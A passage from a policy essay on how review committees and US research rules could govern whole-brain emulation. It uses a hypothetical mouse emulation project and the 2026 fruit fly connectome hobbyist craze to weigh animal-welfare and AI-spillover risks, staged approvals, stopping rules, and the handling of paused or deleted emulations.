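| First brief run | Could bad settings cause distress? | Could anyone steal the model? | 5, 2 | Lower: shared committee | One copy, ten simulated seconds, automatic stop |
| Long runs with a body and learning | Does the mouse show any warning signs? | What would a paper about its learning reveal? | 8, 5 | Upper: national body | A limit on total simulated hours; an outside monitor |
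| Release of the runnable model | What will other people do to their copies? | Could a developer extract the learning rule? | 8, 8 | Upper: national body | Outside scientists submit experiments to a single host |

Spillover first becomes a concern when the team releases data, and the concern grows when the team is ready to publish its methods. It falls during the first run, as long as the team shares nothing outside the project, and peaks when the team releases the model. Welfare risk is close to zero until the model runs. It is high during the long runs and stays high after release, when the team no longer controls what happens to the copies.

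### From the map to a model

The committee should let the Fieldmouse team publish its brain map, because a map can't suffer and so far there's little sign that one would help AI developers much. E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation developing cheaper ways to map brains, does list "blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI systems" among the possible benefits of a mouse connectome, along with safer AI and treatments for brain disorders. But a roadmap for an expensive project is weak evidence that the benefits will arrive.

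The comparison of trained and untrained mice needs more care because it might reveal how the brain learns, especially if the maps label the proteins in each connection. AI developers would be much more interested in that.

Publishing data is also irreversible, and people can start using it quickly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the finished map of the male fly on 3 September 2026. By 6 September, according to Gizmodo (2026), the developer Alex Wormuth had connected the map to the video game Doom. Each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity controls the game. Another developer posted a version for Super Mario 64 the next day, using code written entirely by AI. TechSpot (2026) adds that the code for both projects is public. The hobbyists may have had more than three days, since Schons describes the male map as available in late 2025.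 Turning a mouse map into a working model would take far more effort, but anyone could try, and the committee's conditions on later stages would bind only the Fieldmouse team.

Recording and model fitting can move much faster than a review committee. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Exin, a San Francisco startup, connected a live mouse to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 for three nights. The AI read the mouse's brain and muscle signals and watched it on video. It chose what to show the mouse on four screens and what sounds to play, predicted the response, ran the trial, compared the result with its prediction and updated its model. On the third night it ran 2,185 trials. Its predictions improved each night, but it still predicted single responses and reactions to new stimuli poorly.

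Exin's model is a simulation, but an emulation team could automate its fitting in much the same way. A committee could not review thousands of revisions a night, so it would have to approve limits for the whole process. Exin set some limits of this kind, such as a ban on rapid flashes that might cause a seizure. For Fieldmouse, the main limit would be that the software may fit circuits separately but not join them into a whole brain.

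### Switching the model on

The first run of the whole brain is short, but it's probably the one most likely to go wrong. According to Schons, a detailed model of a single neuron can have 50,000 adjustable values, and researchers often lack the data to determine them, so several incompatible sets of values may fit the data equally well. He warns that model neurons can "spiral into chaos without intervention". In an animal, uncontrolled firing across the whole brain would be a seizure. The committee should require software that automatically stops the run if such firing begins, since ten simulated seconds may pass before anyone reacts.

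Some faults come from the way a computer advances a simulation in small steps of time. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) points out that if the steps are too long, neurons can start firing together when real ones wouldn't. The problem gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, but halving their length typically doubles the computing required. Before the first run, the committee could ask the team to halve the step length in a few isolated circuits and show that the activity hardly changes. This check takes little computing and doesn't require the committee to decide whether a model can feel.

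Linssen and Koene would go further and test many aspects of an emulation, from the firing patterns of its neurons to memory, planning and movement. They see such tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging how faithful a model is. They are writing about human emulations, so most of their tests would be useless for a mouse, but the order they suggest would suit Fieldmouse. The team would check the network's activity in the first brief run, and the committee would authorise long runs only if the activity looked like a healthy mouse's.

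The order matters because a poor model may do more harm the longer it runs. Linssen and Koene warn that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it and that whoever runs it might then be liable. They also think low-quality emulations could develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature.

For the long runs, reviewers would also need to consider what the virtual world should contain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose standard virtual tests for mouse models, including foraging, social interaction and escaping from predators. A realistic predator test would presumably frighten the mouse, if it can feel fear, so reviewers should apply the 2024 policy's rule about less risky methods. A foraging test is enough if the team only wants to know whether the model can navigate. A team that wants to study fear has to justify using the predator, and the national body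 could allow a few short encounters near the end of the project.

### Letting other people run it

Once the team released the file for a mouse model, a company or a wealthy hobbyist could probably rent enough computing power to run a simple version. Schons estimates that a fairly simple mouse model needs 1–2 terabytes of memory. The largest AI chip he mentions has 288 gigabytes, so four to seven of them would hold the model, about as many as fit in one large server. A model with more detailed neurons would need more memory.

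The hobbyists' flies give some idea of what might follow. In Wormuth's Doom project, damage to the player stimulates two of the model fly's dopamine cells as a form of reinforcement. This is probably harmless, because there's no good reason to think the model feels anything. With a faithful mouse emulation, the same few lines of code might hurt it, and someone could leave them running for weeks on a live stream, even if the Fieldmouse team had followed every condition.

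### Why a single review would miss both risks

When the funder decides on the grant in 2028, the model doesn't exist yet. Reviewers can ask whether the project is worthwhile and whether flies would do instead, and they can insist on a plan. They can't know which settings the team will end up with, whether the virtual mouse will behave like a mouse, or whether anyone will discover a learning rule. They would have to guess or impose the strictest conditions on everything, including seven or so years of mapping and recording that pose little risk.

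Eon Systems' fly shows how a risk can arise when separate projects are combined. The wiring map, the brain model, the model of the visual system and the latest version of the virtual body all came out in 2024. Reviewers who looked at those projects separately would not have seen a closed loop of sensing and acting, one of the triggers for a welfare review, because it appeared only when Eon joined the parts. A review just before that step would have caught it.

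A single late review would be no better, because by the time the team wanted to release the model, the long runs would be over and the team might have described the learning rule in a paper.

### Counting the delay

The 2024 policy allows 90 days for the plan and another 90 for the agency's review, so a full review could take 180 days. If Fieldmouse needed a full review at each of the five stages after the proposal, the reviews could take 900 days, or about two and a half years. That is about a quarter of the project's ten years, and longer than the two years in which Eon hopes to emulate a whole mouse brain, according to The Decoder.

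The real delay would be shorter because some reviews could happen while other work continued. The U.S. government held up only the specific experiments that fell into a category, so scanning could continue while reviewers read the plan for fitting the model. Once the model was ready, the team would need to see the results of each step before writing a detailed plan for the next. It couldn't plan the first run until it had fitted the model, the long runs until it had seen the first run, or the release until it had seen the long runs. The reviews of those three plans would still stop the main work for up to 540 days.

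A better arrangement would be one full review at the start that produces a plan with agreed stopping points. At each stopping point, the committee would compare the results with what the plan allows. The totals below assume it has 14 days for each comparison.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Days of review |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of the proposal only | 180 | 180 |
| Full review at all six stages | 6 × 180 | 1,080 |
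| One plan with five stopping points | 180 + (5 × 14) | 250 |
| The same, plus one full review after an unexpected result | 250 + 180 | 430 |

These totals leave out the funder's scientific review and the committee's first deliberations. Fourteen days may also be optimistic for the national body.

The main weakness of a single plan is that it encourages everyone to keep going. The funder might have spent $300 million on a mouse emulation before its first run, and few committees would want to stop the project at that point. Permission should therefore lapse at each stopping point until the committee renews it. A committee could then stall a project by failing to meet, so an overdue decision should pass to the national body.

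The plan will also be years old when the team needs it most. Reviewers in 2028 might allow ten-day runs because nobody yet knows what distress would look like in a simulated brain. If researchers find out in 2033, the committee should be able to change the conditions without restarting the review.

Category 2's six-monthly progress reports might be frequent enough for virology, but software can run much more in that time. If 100 copies of the mouse ran continuously at normal speed, they would live through a combined 50 years between reports. The Fieldmouse team should report every six months or every 1,000 simulated hours, whichever comes first. A ten-day run lasts 240 hours, so the team would report about every four runs.

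### When must the team stop?

Under both the 2024 and 2026 policies, researchers must halt if their work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, and in 2026 the U.S. Government added a 24-hour deadline for reporting it. For an emulation, 24 hours is a reasonable deadline for the report, but the halt should happen much sooner. Software should pause the run within a fraction of a second, and a person can write the report the next morning.

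For Fieldmouse, the plan's list of unexpected results might include firing that spreads across the whole brain, activity in the pain circuits when the planned inputs shouldn't cause any, and a mouse that stops eating or tends a wound. For spillover, the team would stop if the mouse's way of learning turned out to work on tasks unrelated to mice. Pausing the mouse would then achieve very little, so the team would have to pause its papers, talks and code releases.

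The 2026 rules also require researchers to halt a project that has already been reviewed if its "context changes" in a way that increases the risk. For example, another laboratory might publish a simple way to extract learning rules from models like Fieldmouse's. Sharing Fieldmouse's model would then be riskier, even though the project itself had not changed.

Sensitive alarms would sometimes interrupt runs by mistake. If this happened once every 100 simulated hours on average, only about 9% of ten-day runs would finish without an interruption. A full review after each alarm would end the project. Instead, someone outside the team should check the records within a day or two and let the run continue if the cause is a fault already described in the plan. Anything else would go to the committee.

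### What happens to a paused mouse?

Unlike most other experiments, an emulation can stop halfway and continue later as if nothing had happened. This is possible because its software moves from one well-defined state to the next, as Linssen and Koene explain, so the team can stop between two states and save everything. The save has to include the virtual body and its surroundings, or the mouse may resume mid-stride in a different place. For a simple mouse model, the save would take up 1–2 terabytes, about the size of an ordinary hard drive. Presumably the mouse experiences nothing while it is paused, so the committee doesn't have to rush its review.

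If the mouse was in distress when the run stopped, it will be in distress when the run starts again. Before resuming, the team should find the cause and, if possible, correct it in the saved file.

Another option is to go back to an earlier save, which Linssen and Koene discuss as a way to recover from a disaster at a data centre. For Fieldmouse, this would produce a mouse with no memory of what went wrong, although the first mouse would still have gone through it. Scientists would also be tempted to replay the bad episode many times to find the fault, and each replay might be as unpleasant as the original.

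Detailed records would make most replays unnecessary. Recording whether each of 70 million neurons fired in each millisecond takes about 32 terabytes per simulated hour, or 7.6 petabytes for a ten-day run. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a scan of the whole mouse brain fills about an exabyte, more than 100 times as much. A team that can store the scan can therefore store the records of a few long runs. It couldn't store records for hundreds of copies, which is another reason to run only a few.

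If nobody wants to resume the run, the team has to keep the file or delete it. The biological rules favor deletion. Under the 2024 policy, institutions had to ensure that researchers accounted for the pathogens and toxins their work produced, and destroyed them when they were no longer needed. A spillover specialist would probably agree, because nobody can steal a deleted file. A welfare specialist might hesitate because deletion, unlike keeping the file, can't be undone.

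Philosophers have mostly discussed deletion for human emulations. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that deleting one copy of an emulated person is at worst like damaging property if other copies exist, since anyone can restore the person from a backup. He argues that deleting the last copy should count as murder, because society would lose a unique store of knowledge and experiences. Copies of Fieldmouse's mouse would start to differ as soon as they learned different things, so after ten days each would have memories that no other copy had. But society would lose very little if one were deleted. Because Aaronson's argument is about society's loss, it doesn't help a committee decide what to do with a mouse that was suffering when the run stopped.

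Linssen and Koene describe a closer case. An emulated person who was suffering might ask to have the simulation ended and the backups destroyed, much like someone asking for euthanasia. A mouse can't ask for this, but in animal research, scientists often agree in advance on the point at which they will kill an animal to spare it further pain. Pausing an emulation stops the pain just as well, so deletion would only add a guarantee that nobody could start that run again. If the saved mouse was in severe distress and the team had good records of what happened, that guarantee would probably be worth having.

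In most other cases the committee should keep the saved mouse file temporarily. The 2024 policy required institutions to keep review records for at least three years after a project ended, and the committee could keep the file for the same period. The team would encrypt it and store it offline, and someone outside the team would hold one of two keys. After three years, the committee would decide again what to do with the file, with a better idea of what the mouse had been through.

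## Which emulation projects would such a review reach?

Current US rules would not require review of a project because it emulates a brain, since they cover only research on harmful organisms and toxins. If the government extended them to emulation, they would mainly bind universities and other institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research. They would not apply to most companies, foreign laboratories and hobbyists.

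### How federal money creates the obligation

The imaginary Fieldmouse team had to obey its committee because a public funder was paying. In the real American system, a university likewise accepts an agency's terms along with a grant, and follows them because it could otherwise lose that grant and others. An institution with hundreds of federal grants therefore has a strong incentive to comply, while a startup with no federal grants has little.

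Both policies also used grants to influence research the government doesn't fund. In 2026 the U.S. government required the institutions it funds to evaluate all their life sciences research and report any risky projects.

Once an institution has reported a privately funded experiment, it is largely left to oversee the work itself. The national board reviews only projects that a federal agency is considering funding, and the policy merely encourages institutions to develop procedures for stopping dangerous work funded by other sources. A university could apparently report the same privately funded experiment every year and continue it. According to the policy, stopping all such work would require legislation.

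### Who pays for emulation work?

The table supposes that the government had added brain emulation to each policy.

| Who pays, and where | Example | Under the 2024 rules | Under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | A project like MICrONS, the mouse cortex map that IARPA funded | Full review if the project met the triggers | Signed statement from every applicant, and national review of borderline projects |
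| Private funder, at an institution with federal life sciences money | A charity's grant to a US university | The institution might have to confirm that it reviewed the work | The institution must evaluate the work and report risky projects yearly |
| Company or institute with no such money | A startup such as Eon, unless it takes federal grants | Encouragement only | Encouragement, with a warning about future funding |
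| Foreign laboratory with no US money | Fudan's human-sized model | None | None |
| Individual at home | The fly that played Doom | None | None |

A company can move between these rows. The U.S. Government counts corporations as research institutions, so a startup that accepted one federal life sciences grant would have to check all its life sciences research. It could avoid this by turning down the grant. Flourish, the brain-inspired AI startup that reportedly raised $500 million, could easily do without one.

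Projects can also pass from one kind of organisation to another. Davi Bock's laboratory, then at the privately funded Janelia campus, took the 21 million images behind the 2024 map of a female fly's brain, according to Princeton University. A consortium led from Princeton turned the images into a wiring map, Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a brain model, and Eon gave the model a body. Grant conditions at Princeton could have governed how the consortium released its map, but they wouldn't have bound Eon, which could use the map without taking a grant.

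### Why federal funding isn't enough

If NIH paid for the whole of Fieldmouse, the 2026 policy would require the team to state in writing whether its work was, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research. The team could truthfully answer no, because both definitions require a biological agent, and a mouse, a preserved brain and a computer file are not biological agents. If the team used a virus to carry genes into the mouse's neurons, a reviewer might ask about the virus but would not ask what the finished model might feel. The 2024 policy would have given the same result.

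Even without this obstacle, the exemption for purely computational research would leave out the running of the emulation.

One clause bans federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, such as China, whether or not it involves a biological agent. The ban could therefore cover brain mapping by accident. It would block US funding for a harmless map of a mouse brain in Shanghai, even though it would allow funding for a far riskier emulation in Boston.

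The signed statement could still be useful. Neuroscientists who apply for federal life sciences money will have to sign it anyway, so agencies could add two questions to the form, asking whether the team will run a model that might suffer and whether it is looking for a general learning rule. Most applicants could answer in a few minutes. But a team that applied for a computer science grant might never see the form.

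### The male fly in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, *Cell* published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), which maps the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system and compares it with female wiring. The project took about ten years. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that the team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year. The map has about 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, which Eon's fly lacked, so scientists can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

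The money for the male fruit fly connectome came mainly from Britain's Medical Research Council, the Wellcome Trust and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American nonprofit that runs Janelia. UK Research and Innovation also lists two smaller funders, but no US federal agency. According to HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), Google's software traced the neurons, and experts at Janelia and Cambridge corrected and labelled them. Even if the US rules had covered emulation, they would have applied only indirectly, through any federal life sciences grants that the American partners held for other work.

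The data had been public for almost a year by then. HHMI Janelia's *Release notes* (2026) date the first version to 5 October 2025 and the second, with minor corrections, to 8 June 2026. The licence lets people use the map for anything, including commercial products, as long as they give credit. Popular AI puts the file of connections at 1.1 gigabytes, which would take about a minute and a half to download over 100-megabit home internet. The craze began only after the *Cell* paper, so publicity seems to have mattered more than access.

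The game projects began on 5 September, when Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected a model of a fly's brain to a fly in Minecraft, according to Huxiu. Events in the game stimulated the model's neurons, and the resulting activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed itself or looked for food. Versions for Doom and Super Mario 64 followed over the next two days. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes Mario jumping about and repeatedly bumping into walls. Another user trained a fly to form the letters Y, M, C and A in response to four different tones.

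People also had virtual flies park cars, slice kebab meat, solve Rubik's cubes and post on LinkedIn. One version controlled a robot, and some people launched joke cryptocurrencies.

Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and concluded that most of those he could check were not "real". In a complete simulation, signals would enter through the fly's sensory neurons, pass through the mapped wiring and leave through the neurons that control movement. The movement would change what the fly sensed next. The Beat Saber fly, however, made little use of what it saw, and in other projects extra training had made the fly's own wiring largely irrelevant.

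Mineault thinks that making the whole loop work through intact wiring is still a research problem. But he thinks the nerve cord could make a big difference, because a simulated brain can now control a virtual body through the fly's own motor wiring. Hobbyists may therefore get closer to a complete simulation without a new map.

### What a review could have changed

A committee that saw the map before October 2025 would have had little reason to hold it back, because the map, like Fieldmouse's, posed little risk by itself. The committee could have asked the team to publish a short guide with the data, explaining what the map leaves out and what a simulation would need before anyone should worry about its welfare. It could also have asked for a licence requiring users to report any simulation with a complete loop from sensing to movement. The requirement would have been hard to enforce, but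 it would have given the committee a list of people to contact.

After the release, nobody could have recalled the copies. The Doom fly would arguably have met two of the welfare triggers suggested earlier, a closed loop and active pain or reward circuits. But its creator, Alex Wormuth, posted it on social media and streamed it live, and no institution had to review it first.

It is less clear whether a review would reach Smith's project. Georgia Tech receives federal research money, and the 2026 policy applies to all life sciences research at such an institution, but the policy doesn't specify whether a graduate student's fly in Minecraft would count as life sciences research.

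The organisations behind the map still had some influence. Mineault notes that Google's AI account, with 2.4 million followers, posted about the public's experiments. A plan agreed before release could have required Google to link such posts to the guide. The links might have calmed people who feared that someone was torturing flies, and taught hobbyists what to avoid if the models improve.

The lack of control did no obvious harm in this case, and Mineault was pleased that the public enjoyed the science. A similar craze over a faithful mouse model would be much more worrying. Gizmodo reports that Google is already working with researchers on fish and mouse connectomes.

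### Conditions from private funders

Private funders could attach conditions like NIH's to their grants. HHMI, Wellcome and the Medical Research Council could have required a review before the fly map came out, wherever the work took place. Few organisations can afford to map a large brain, so an agreement among a handful of them would probably cover most early mammal projects.

The main objection is that funders may not want such conditions. Charities usually want scientists to share their data as widely as possible. Investors in a company like Flourish are paying for the spillover a committee might want to limit. A funder's terms also bind only the people it pays, so they would have had no effect on Wormuth.

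Shared laboratories could also require every user to accept a review, even those with private funding. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Bock, now at the University of Vermont, wants to offer electron microscopy to researchers who don't have it, and a facility like this could set that condition. But he plans many small projects that compare samples, which hardly need review. And if the technology spreads to enough laboratories, a team that dislikes one facility's rules can go to another.

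### Controlled access to data

Janelia already has some of the tools needed to control access to its fly map. To query the online database from their own programs, users must create an account and get an access token. However, HHMI Janelia's *Download the dataset* offers all the connectome data for bulk download. Under a stricter system, Janelia would remove the bulk download, ask users what they planned to do and let them analyse the data only on its own computers.

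Restricting access to the fly wiring map would have stopped most of the September projects. It would also have obstructed Cho and colleagues, who used the public map to test whether fly wiring helps a network to learn, and made it harder for outsiders to find errors. A single leak would make the restriction permanently ineffective. The map poses almost no risk, so accepting these drawbacks makes little sense.

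The case is much stronger for a runnable mouse emulation, because a copy could be enough to cause harm. A simple model of 1–2 terabytes would take one or two days to download on the same home connection, so its size would do little to prevent copying. With the single host proposed earlier, someone could at least refuse an experiment.

### Checks by journals

Journals could ask authors for a record of how long an emulation ran and what happened to it, much as they ask for evidence that a committee approved an animal experiment. In its 2026 policy, the U.S. Government includes a mild version of this for pathogens. It suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous research, and it requires authors to describe their precautions in a cover letter if a journal asks.

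Scientists want to publish in good journals, so review by journals would reach university researchers and some companies, regardless of who funded them. But it would often come too late. The fly data had been public for almost eleven months when the *Cell* paper appeared. By the time an editor read a paper about a mouse emulation, any suffering would already have happened. Eon announced its fly in a video and a blog post, and the hobbyists used social media, so no editor could have stopped them.

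Journals would be more useful if they announced their requirements years in advance. A team that knew it needed a welfare record to publish would have to start keeping one before the first run.

### A board created by law

Congress is considering a national board for pathogen research. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. The President would appoint its nine members, including five scientists from outside the government and two national security experts. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (Redfield and Moffit, 2026) supports the bill and argues that the final decision on risky grants should pass from NIH to an independent commission.

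The bill has made little progress recently. The Senate's homeland security committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The committee sent it to the full Senate on 17 September 2025, the last action that Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* records. PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* shows the House version still in committee. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so both bills will lapse unless it passes one within a month. Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) notes that the committee approved the previous version by 8 votes to 1, but the full Senate never voted on it.

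Passing the bill would not bring brain emulation under review. The board would review only federal funding, so it would not cover companies or hobbyists working without it. The U.S. Senate text also limits "high-risk" research to work on dangerous pathogens. The board could vote to add new kinds of dual-use research, but they would still have to involve such a pathogen, which would exclude an emulated mouse.

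The earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), was broader. It covered any life sciences research that had "a potential dual use nature" or could threaten public health, safety or national security, and its list of fields included bioinformatics and medical image analysis. A determined board might have argued that a federally funded brain map threatened national security by speeding up AI. The board would have struggled to justify a review on welfare grounds, because an emulation's suffering doesn't endanger the public.

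A law that reached private emulation work would need to regulate the activity itself. Birch's proposed licence for companies that might create artificial sentience candidates is one possible model. Congress could require a licence to run or release an emulation of a whole mammal brain and exempt insect emulations.

Lawmakers would first have to define an emulation, though scientists still argue about what counts as one. Enforcement would be difficult, since inspectors can't see what every computer is running and people in other countries could ignore an American licence. Restrictions on publishing models could also face a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

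Enforcement would be easier if the law focused on a few organisations. Most people would have to rent servers to run even a simple mouse model, so Congress could put the duty on whoever releases such a model and on the companies that rent out the servers. The rental companies would need a reliable way to recognise an emulation among their customers' programs, which might mean looking at private data. The approach would also stop working once an ordinary computer could run a mouse model.

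### Voluntary review

Laboratories could adopt a review without waiting for Congress. The field is small, so a few prominent groups could set an example by sending their projects to a shared committee. A voluntary committee could also start work before anyone agreed on a legal definition of an emulation, and its decisions would provide the kind of worked examples that American biosafety staff said they lacked.

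The people who most need a review are the least likely to volunteer for one. A careful company might pause for months while a rival went ahead, and customers might never know that the rival had skipped review. Where the concern is spillover, the rival would also be free to use whatever the careful company declined to publish.

Funders and journals could make joining more attractive by accepting the committee's record in place of their own checks. Few hobbyists would fill in a form before putting an emulated fly in a video game, so they need something easier. Whoever publishes a mouse brain map could also publish official simulation software that keeps the pain circuits off, limits the length of each run and records what happens. Anyone could change those settings, but many people would keep them if the official software was the easiest to use.
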